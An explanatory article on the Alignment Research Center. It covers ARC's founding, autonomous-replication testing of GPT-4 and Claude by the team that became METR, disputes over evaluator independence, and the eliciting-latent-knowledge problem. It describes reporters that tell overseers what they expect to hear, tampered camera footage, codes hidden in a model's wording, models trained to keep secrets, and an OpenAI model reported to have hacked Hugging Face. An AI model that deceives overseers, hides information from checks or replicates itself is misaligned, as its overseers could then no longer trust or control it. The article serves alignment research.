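# The Alignment Research Center: Paul Christiano's 2021 founding and how its agenda changed

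## The founding of ARC and the team that became METR

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, where he did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. ARC's theorists first posed the problem of how to get a model to report what it knows, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. They later looked for ways to explain and predict a neural network's behavior from its internal structure. A second team at ARC tested whether commercial models could do dangerous things on their own. In December 2023 that team became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Christiano left for a US government post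 in 2024 and was running ARC again by August 2026.

### What ARC set out to solve

Christiano described ARC's subject as intent alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its operators want, whether or not it succeeds. The definition deliberately excludes competence, so an assistant that misreads a calendar and books the wrong flight still counts as aligned if it was trying to help. An assistant that books the right flight but pads the bill only when nobody is checking is not aligned, however competent it may be. Greater capability tends to reduce errors like the misread calendar, but it doesn't stop an assistant from padding bills and may make the padding harder to spot.

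The worry comes from how developers build these systems. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and the biggest models have trillions of them. To train a network, a computer runs it on examples, scores the outputs, nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this over and over. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows. Training selects for weights that score well on the examples, but many different sets of weights can do that and still produce different behavior elsewhere. If people checked every answer during training, a network that always answers truthfully would get the same score as one that does so only when it predicts a check. The difference would show up in situations that training did not cover, perhaps only after some harm.

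### The announcement of April 2021

Christiano announced ARC on 27 April 2021 in a post of a few paragraphs, *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021). He had left OpenAI at the end of January and had since been planning, doing some theory, setting up the organization and taking time off. He was ARC's only staff member at the time.

Christiano was "pretty optimistic". He saw a "good chance" that the work would bring big improvements in alignment within the next few years, and a good chance that leading machine-learning labs would adopt them. His immediate goal was a small team working productively on theory. Over the medium term, and maybe quite soon, he also expected to implement and study the resulting techniques, help labs adopt them, and work on forecasting and strategy. The post contains no technical program, and one commenter asked which kind of theoretical computer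 science he had in mind.

Christiano was more specific in a question-and-answer thread from the same period, when a reader asked for ARC's theory of change, the concrete steps by which its research would lead to a better future. He answered that the first projects would look for algorithmic ideas, ideally a complete algorithm, that worked well in practice, that labs could adopt right away, and that would leave everyone much better placed for later, harder alignment problems. If ARC found one, he was reasonably optimistic about getting it used. He would describe it publicly, talk to people at the labs, consult for labs that wanted help implementing it, and advise people pressing labs to take alignment seriously on what to ask for. Even if adoption proved hard, he thought the field would be better off with a proposal its members felt good about advocating.

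He also had a looser route in mind, in which ARC could give labs well-argued advice about which algorithms to use or about deployment decisions. Labs that cared would follow it, and labs that only wanted to look responsible to their employees, funders or competitors might also adopt it as best practice.

Nearly all of this depends on finding the algorithm. The fallback does too, since researchers can't unite behind a proposal that nobody has. Only the advice on deployment could go ahead without a theoretical breakthrough, and ARC's second team ended up doing something close to that.

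By December 2021 ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted to hire one or two more. *ARC is hiring!*, published the same day as the report on eliciting latent knowledge, offered full-time salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year. Applicants needed no background in alignment, but ARC wanted people who enjoyed proposing algorithms and then finding counterexamples to them. The notice also stated ARC's aim more precisely than the founding post had. ARC was looking for strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the resulting models worked internally.

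### Measuring present models: ARC Evals

A theorist in ARC's sense asks whether a method would still work on a model far more capable than any that exists, so a single conceivable failure counts against the method even if no current model fails that way. An evaluator asks what a particular model can do now, and gets an answer within weeks, but that answer is out of date once the next model arrives.

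ARC began evaluation work in 2022 under Beth Barnes. In a notice dated 9 September 2022, Barnes advertised for a researcher and a web developer or engineer to join the "evaluations project", according to *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong. The project soon took the name ARC Evals. According to its old homepage, Barnes ran a small team of employees and contractors, with advice from Christiano, then ARC's chief executive, and from Holden Karnofsky. The homepage also described the project as "largely siloed from ARC's other work", though the two shared a name and a legal entity.

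Barnes and her colleagues argued that the team was needed because a company should not be alone in deciding whether to develop or release a model that brought a significant risk of global catastrophe. They started by testing for "autonomous replication", the ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. It is hard to imagine a model without this ability escaping human control for long, so a model's failure on the test supports a simple safety argument that anyone can check. Once a model passes, its developer needs another argument, for instance that strong security stops anyone stealing it or that the model is demonstrably aligned.

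In a typical test, the researchers put the model in a loop that repeatedly prompted it for its next action. The prompt contained instructions for running code on a remote server, controlling a web browser and reasoning "out loud", along with a task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on the server. The researchers carried out proposed actions that were safe and legal and sent the model the results, but simulated the results of actions that could do real harm. If the model wrote an email, for example, a researcher intercepted it and replied as the recipient. The researchers also watched where the model got stuck and made small changes to the prompt to see whether a little help would get it through.

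In early 2023 Barnes's team ran such tests on GPT-4, before OpenAI released it, and on Anthropic's model Claude. ARC Evals wrote on its homepage that, overall, even the most capable public models did not seem able to take fairly basic steps toward autonomous replication. The team added that its evaluations were not yet robust, and that it had not fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to fix their weaknesses.

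ARC had limited access to GPT-4. OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanied the release, states that ARC saw several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the team later asked people not to regard the work as an audit of either model. The evaluations were informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements. The evaluators had no right to share their findings outside the labs, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect decisions about releasing the models.

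The pilots are therefore weaker evidence than "ARC tested GPT-4 and it could not replicate" suggests. They showed that some early versions fell well short with modest prompting. A model that fails under those conditions may still succeed with better prompting or some fine-tuning. The upper limit of a model's abilities is what matters for safety, and testers learn little about it unless they make a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance.

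On 1 August 2023 the team published a fuller account, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four simple agents, each a language model combined with a program that lets it act, and gave them 12 tasks relevant to autonomous replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on harder ones. The team warned that these results gave little assurance about the next generation of models, and that fine-tuning existing models might produce much more competent agents.

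After GPT-4 failed a task that involved counting the dogs in an image, a surprised reader gave a version of it to ChatGPT without an agent program, passing back only the error messages. ChatGPT wrote a script, downloaded some ready-made image models and produced reasonable counts. The reader could not tell whether the model had improved in the meantime or whether the result depended heavily on the setup around it. This was only one quick try, but either explanation would weaken the reassurance the test was meant to provide.

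### The spin-out

ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC in the coming months, and on 4 December it became METR. METR's *Updates* page explains that the team's incubation period at ARC was ending and that it would now be a standalone nonprofit. That explanation doesn't mention a disagreement over research, and the two groups were already so separate that the split probably changed little in their daily work.

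In the week after the September announcement, the team also described and endorsed "responsible scaling policies", under which a developer bases its safeguards on its models' tested capabilities. According to METR, many AI developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. In this case, at least, work that began at ARC influenced leading labs' practices, though through measurement and advice.

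METR is now much larger than the project Barnes began, with commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. For its recent *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews with employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and attributed most of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimate is imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

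### Are the evaluators independent?

Access of this kind depends on the companies' goodwill, and in September 2026 critics questioned METR's ties with them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, said flatly that it is not.

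Gyges began with METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself. METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models, which Gyges estimated were worth millions of dollars. One of the personal ties goes back to ARC, as Karnofsky, the adviser listed on the old ARC Evals homepage, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

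Christiano served on METR's board and as a technical adviser, though METR's *Paul Christiano* page now lists him as no longer affiliated. METR investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that Christiano is married to one of the lead outside investigators. Christiano had also just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had concluded, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs. Companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to judge what models can do.

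In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extended the complaint to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that has called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found the same people on multiple members' boards and argued that much of the members' money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in risks from AI.

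METR's rules answer part of this. It bars donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. The free tokens are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also states that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR uses its free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, which saves it real money. Whether this makes METR dependent is a matter of degree, and with $71 million in commitments it could presumably buy many tokens itself.

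METR's publications read as independent. In November 2026 it released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside the acceleration study. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Yet Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the acceleration study, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take the conclusions largely on trust, so friendships and shared offices matter. Gyges's point about authority is also well supported, because METR can publish or walk away but cannot compel anything. METR had itself written in its auditing post that it did not claim to provide meaningful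 oversight, while the comparison with bank supervisors came from Amodei.

### Who has led ARC

Christiano ran ARC from its founding until he went to work for the US government. *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), a staff page created on 17 April 2024 by the federal standards agency NIST, names him as head of AI safety at the agency's US AI Safety Institute. His job was to design and conduct tests of frontier models for abilities relevant to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. He later served as technical lead at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

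Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, led the organization while Christiano was away. By early August 2026 Christiano had returned as executive director to push ARC's research on explaining neural networks for at least the next six months. Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. ARC was looking for a chief of staff and someone to lead its automation work, and Christiano expected ARC to grow quickly. He continued to work one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

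On 9 September 2026 Christiano took on a third position, at OpenAI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he has a seat on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less precisely that he was joining both boards. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs and which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. In his government role he recuses himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

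In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He did not intend his joining as an endorsement or a criticism of the company's safety practices, and he wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

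## Eliciting latent knowledge, the report and the prize

ARC published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in December 2021. The problem, known as ELK, is how to elicit facts that a model has worked out but that its trainers cannot see. The report explains it with an imaginary vault.

### The diamond and the camera

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't work the machinery, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is a predictor, a neural network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage that model rates highly.

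A powerful search may find a plan that only looks good. For example, a plan might let a robber take the diamond but leave the camera showing a picture of it, so the judges see a diamond on its pedestal and approve. Extra cameras would help for a while, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims for safety that doesn't depend on people staying ahead of a system that searches for ways to fool them.

The predictor forecast the faked footage correctly, so its internal state must contain information about the tampering. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an answer based on that state, she could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

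Christiano and colleagues did not formally define what a model "knows". They kept to flagrant cases, in which a model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event happened. They also wanted the honest model to take only a little more computation to train than the ordinary one, and to do its original job about as well and as fast.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

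The obvious approach is to attach a reporter to the predictor. A reporter is an extra part of the network that has access to the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions about it. People train it on situations they fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy, and hope it will also answer honestly when they can't check its answers.

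At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in that training. A direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and puts it into words. A human simulator takes the predicted footage, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, they would respond as follows:

| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
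|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in plain view | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber fakes the footage and takes it | It is there | No | Yes |

In the first two situations, both reporters match the human labels, so training on those labels doesn't favor either one. The reporters would give different answers about the faked footage, but people can't label it correctly because it fools them. Including it anyway would make things worse, since the trainers would write "yes" and so reward the human simulator for copying their mistake. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly sets such mistakes aside and assumes perfect labels, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

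### When the concepts don't match

The direct translator also has to turn the predictor's concepts into human ones. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats both the predictor and the human as using a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. Translation is easy in this case, because a short program can check each point for a diamond.

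Other mismatches could be much worse. A predictor might work with atoms, with abstractions that no person has thought of, or with a mess of computations that has no short description. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, called learning the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty.

AI assistants could teach people more about the world, which would let them label harder cases. But training a network to predict something may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain it. The report's example was a model that predicts a protein's shape, compared with one that also explains why the protein folds that way. People would then run out of budget before they understood everything the predictor represents, and a reporter could still do well in training by simulating these better-informed people.

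### Builder against breaker

ARC structured its work on ELK as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a conceivable world in which the strategy produces a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely. The builder can argue that the world is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter after all. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new strategy.

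One of the builder's proposals was to penalize complexity during training. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while a direct translator only needs a mapping between two sets of concepts. The mapping seems simpler, so the penalty should make training more likely to produce a direct translator.

The breaker replies that the human simulator's size depends only on the human, while the translator's dictionary grows with the predictor. Suppose the predictor represents the world as low-level physics and the owner asks how many people are in the room. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and eventually to people. With enough layers in between, its dictionary becomes longer than the model of a person, so the penalty selects the human simulator.

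Another proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predicted footage comes last, "downstream" of everything that causes it. A human simulator needs that footage, but a direct translator needs only the earlier results that give the diamond's location. The builder therefore penalizes a reporter for relying on late results, and for doing a lot of computation of its own, so that it can't rerun the predictor from the beginning.

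A counterexample to this is a competent robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter could take a shortcut by answering "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. If this ever saves computation during training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter then misses the theft.

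At least one proposal failed less clearly, because "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" could not rule out that a well-chosen training set would make human simulation slower than translation. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The prize

ARC then invited outsiders to play the builder. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies submitted by 15 February 2022. Entries could win without solving ELK. To earn $5,000, an entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had published, so that the breaker would need to invent a new one. The $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that was either promising enough or required a new idea to break. ARC also paid $11,000 for four earlier proposals.

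In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, who later led ARC, won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. ARC received 197 proposals in total, according to the final results it posted on LessWrong. It awarded $274,000 in all, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

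Many entrants proposed the same ideas. Some suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change when the real situation changes but the footage doesn't. ARC replied that a human simulator could earn this reward without answering truthfully, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

Other proposals would have rewarded a reporter for giving answers that help a second AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could pass that test by hiding a code in its wording. Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers, but ARC pointed out that a reporter might still hide information in details that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

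Another family of proposals relied on continuity. If a robber put a screen in front of the camera faster on each of ten attempts, until the movement fit between two frames, a human simulator would say that the diamond was stolen in the first nine attempts and abruptly switch to saying it was safe on the tenth. Training could therefore penalize sudden jumps in the reporter's answers. But if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, a tiny change inside the network, such as adding the word "not", can greatly change what it represents, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

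Several entrants proposed training reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, hoping that small updates would be enough to keep an initially honest reporter honest. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that acquires a completely different way of making predictions partway through the series. The honest reporter would then need a second method for translating the predictor's knowledge into answers, and simulating a human might be easier to add.

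No entry solved the problem. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, which found some of the ideas new but had already considered most of the approaches. In the comments, Mark Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick, and he gave "maybe 1/3rd chance" to a full worst-case solution.

### How strong is the argument?

A commenter on the prize results objected to ARC's worst-case standard. The commenter argued that training data always fits many possible models, so a solution has to assume something about a model's structure, and that ARC ruled this out by demanding a method that works for every model. Xu had written that ARC would probably not relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason why the original problem was impossible.

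In the report, Christiano and colleagues argued that a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, before there is time to develop another, and that the failure may be hard to study before it becomes dangerous. They also thought theory was faster, because a researcher can find flaws in many proposals on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

These are good reasons to look for a worst-case solution, but they don't show that the counterexamples are likely to occur. The contest rules listed nine unhelpful features a situation might have, and an entry had to handle all of them together or explain why some were impossible. The predictor, for example, could be arbitrarily large and still have a description shorter than a model of one human. Real networks may never combine all nine features. A strategy that loses the game could therefore work on every model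 anyone builds, though its developers would have no guarantee of that beforehand.

The inference that training will find the bad reporter because both reporters fit the data is weaker still, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not make it. The report says it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and that it is plausible at first sight that translation is the most natural way to answer. In practice, mistakes in the labels would push training toward the human simulator. How strongly a network's own tendencies push it toward translation instead is an empirical question.

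Methods for ELK are also hard to test, because ELK concerns answers that people can't check, so an experimenter can't tell whether a method worked. Researchers have therefore used substitute problems in which they know the truth but the model, for some reason, doesn't output it.

### Looking for truth inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels altogether. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for each. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, then gave each statement a probability of being true. Calling these probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, they trained the probe to minimize

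(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from outputting 50% for every statement.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead the models. This didn't mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on its activations stayed above 82%. The experiment shows that models can represent facts they fail to state, but people could have answered all these questions themselves, so it doesn't test the case where a model understands something that people don't.

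A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the formula is not specific to truth, because any yes-no feature of a question can get a perfect score. If p⁺ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and p⁻ is the reverse, both terms are zero.

They also showed that this happens in practice. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing movie reviews, accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to tell the two words apart. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. This closely resembles a human simulator, but the prompt made Alice unusually prominent, and with a model trained to follow instructions, the effect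 was as clear only when the prompt emphasized her even more.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) reported more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the models were trained to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. They used 12 datasets and eight base models, producing 96 quirky models.

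They then trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked true statements above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.79. The floor, for probes that follow Bob's errors, was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87, so the method recovered about 75% of the gap. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%. A detector that had seen only Alice's easy questions could also separate Bob's hard examples from Alice's with a score of 0.95. This was an early test of mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC had by then taken up as an approach to ELK.

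This is evidence that honest answers can generalize from easy questions to hard ones. But the researchers had trained the models to give the right answers as Alice, and people could check the answers even to the hard questions. The probes were also too simple to simulate a person, since a linear probe can only pick out something the model already represents. ARC's reporter could be large enough to simulate one.

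### Hidden knowledge in recent models

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues later trained three models to keep secrets. One gave advice suited to a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender, another followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the third gave hints about a word it would never say. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret.

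The most effective trick was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This worked more than 90% of the time for the gender and the instruction but much less well for the word. Tools that read activations also helped, though less, partly because a model that refuses to answer may not need to retrieve the secret. The researchers acknowledged that a few rounds of ordinary conversation might have been enough. The guesser also knew what sort of secret to look for, and the models could easily put it into words. Starting the reply would not help against a human simulator, because its answer never depended on where the diamond was.

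In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a less artificial case, Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. They chose 90 questions that one of two Qwen3 models often got wrong, on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and tested both models on them. Both sometimes answered truthfully, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

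The methods that most reliably produced more truthful answers were removing the usual chat format, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and training it to be honest about unrelated matters. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. The censored models could identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could. But no method removed every falsehood, even though the researchers could check the answers against a list of more than 1,500 known facts, which ELK's trainers would not have.

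Training without human labels has meanwhile been applied to commercial models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model labels its own training data by searching for labels that fit together. The paper reports using this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average scored about as well as a version trained on human labels. The assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

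Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that the usual tests overstate how well such methods work, because truth tends to be the most prominent feature in the data. They built datasets where it isn't. One contained political statements, and most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. They also tested ARC's original idea of training a model on easy questions, in this case which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would answer harder ones honestly. None of the methods was reliable, and combining them helped only partly. Because the tasks were well within human ability, these failures are stronger evidence against the methods than earlier successes on similar tasks are for them.

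The closest thing so far to ARC's reporter is the activation oracle, a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found that oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when the input text gave no sign of them and the oracles had never trained on a fine-tuned model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines whether an oracle can acquire blind spots for the information it is supposed to reveal. An oracle learns from questions its trainers can answer, so good scores on those questions don't establish that it will translate activations honestly when the trainers don't know the answer.

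## Heuristic arguments as explanations of neural networks

The two reporters in ELK give the same answers in training for different reasons, so during 2022 ARC began to study those reasons. If researchers could explain why a model predicts that the diamond will stay on camera, they could check whether the same explanation holds in a new case. They needed a definition of "explanation" that a computer could use, even for a network that nobody understands. ARC's candidate was the heuristic argument, a reasoned but unproved case for an estimate that further arguments can revise.

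### Counting twin primes

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses twin primes as its first example, following a blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A computer can count the pairs below one million, but a person can estimate the number closely by reasoning alone.

A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is roughly one in seven near 1,000 and one in fourteen near a million. With no reason yet to think that n being prime affects whether n + 2 is prime, the natural guess is to multiply the two probabilities, which gives a chance of about 1/(ln n)² that both are prime. Adding this up for every n below a million predicts about 6,250 such pairs. (The paper's simpler formula applies the rate near a million to all the smaller numbers,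 and gives 5,239.) Multiplying the probabilities relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason not to.

Every prime except 2 is odd, and if n is odd then so is n + 2, which makes n + 2 twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This doubles the estimate to about 12,500. For neither number to be a multiple of 3, n must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This happens a third of the time, but the chance would be 2/3 × 2/3, or four ninths, if the two were independent. Correcting for this reduces the estimate by a quarter, to about 9,370. The correction for each prime p above 2 is to multiply the estimate by 1 − 1/(p − 1)². The correction for 5 brings it to about 8,780, and all the larger primes together bring it to about 8,250. The true count is 8,169, so the final estimate is 1% too high.

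The method can also fail badly. It predicts with probability 1 that n and n + 1 are both prime for infinitely many n, unless the argument accounts for the fact that one of the two numbers is always even. Other errors are harder to spot. Heuristic reasoning predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none. Finding the mistake requires a complicated identity that turns any solution into further ones, which shows that the cases are not independent. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for chance, but not for the possibility that someone has missed a connection of this kind.

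### How it differs from proof, sampling and interpretation

Heuristic arguments are much easier to find than proofs because a proof has to rule out every possible connection between n and n + 2, while a heuristic argument only has to account for the known ones. Based on a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, but they warned readers not to take the figure too seriously.

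If sampling shows that a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, that is better evidence that it usually outputs 1 than a heuristic argument, which may leave something out. But sampling would give the same result if someone rewrote the circuit in an unrecognizable form that computes the same function, so it doesn't reveal what in the circuit produces the 1s. Sampling is also impractical for very rare events, since telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples.

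Interpretability researchers also want to know why a network behaves as it does, but they want an explanation that a person can follow. A formal heuristic argument only needs to be checkable by a program. Christiano and colleagues were not sure that all networks work in ways people can understand, or that formal proofs exist even for simple properties of very small networks. They hoped heuristic arguments would be easier to find than understandable explanations or proofs.

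### The missing estimator

Computers can already check formal proofs. ARC wanted a counterpart for heuristic arguments, which it called a heuristic estimator. This program would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and output a best guess of its value. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, its estimates should be consistent with any proofs it is given, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change them.

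ARC did not require every heuristic argument to improve the estimate, because even a correct argument can make it worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their total is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the total is −1, so the proof has moved the guess further from the truth. Someone could exploit this by choosing which true arguments to present, a serious weakness if an untrusted AI supplies them.

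The simplest estimator for a circuit treats the inputs of every gate as independent. In the paper's example, this method estimates that each of two gates has a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, and that there is a 30/64 chance that exactly one of them does. The true probability that exactly one does is 1/4, because the gates share an input and tend to output the same value. ARC's best attempt, cumulant propagation, tracks selected correlations, but it often gave probability estimates below 0 or above 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

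Part of the difficulty was filling in the correlations that an estimator hasn't computed. For example, five quantities, y₁ to y₅, might each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between neighbors and the other covariances unknown. If the estimator sets the unknown covariances to zero, the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ is −2.2, which is impossible. If it assumes that covariance falls with distance, to 0.9², 0.9³ and so on, the variance is a reasonable value of about 1. The paper has a fast method for chains like this one, but not for arbitrary patterns of missing entries.

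In May 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems in matrix completion, the task of filling in a table's missing numbers. It received submissions it considered useful, but no complete solution.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it is given already imply that its estimate is five too low, the estimate should have been five higher. If G(Y | π) is the estimate of Y given arguments π, the simplest version of the requirement is G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0. Stronger versions proved hard to check for any particular estimator. The researchers also tried requiring the errors to average zero over a whole class of problems, but ran into obstacles in both of the estimation problems they studied. Two years after the first paper, ARC had a better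 description of the estimator it wanted but had not yet found one.

### Flagging an output with unusual causes

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains how such arguments might solve the vault problem. The trainers collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and is safe. They then use the predictor's weights to find a mechanistic explanation of why it predicts a picture of a safe diamond. Perhaps the predictor represents a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light into the camera. When it also predicts a picture of a safe diamond for a new plan, the trainers check whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction, and reject the plan if it doesn't.

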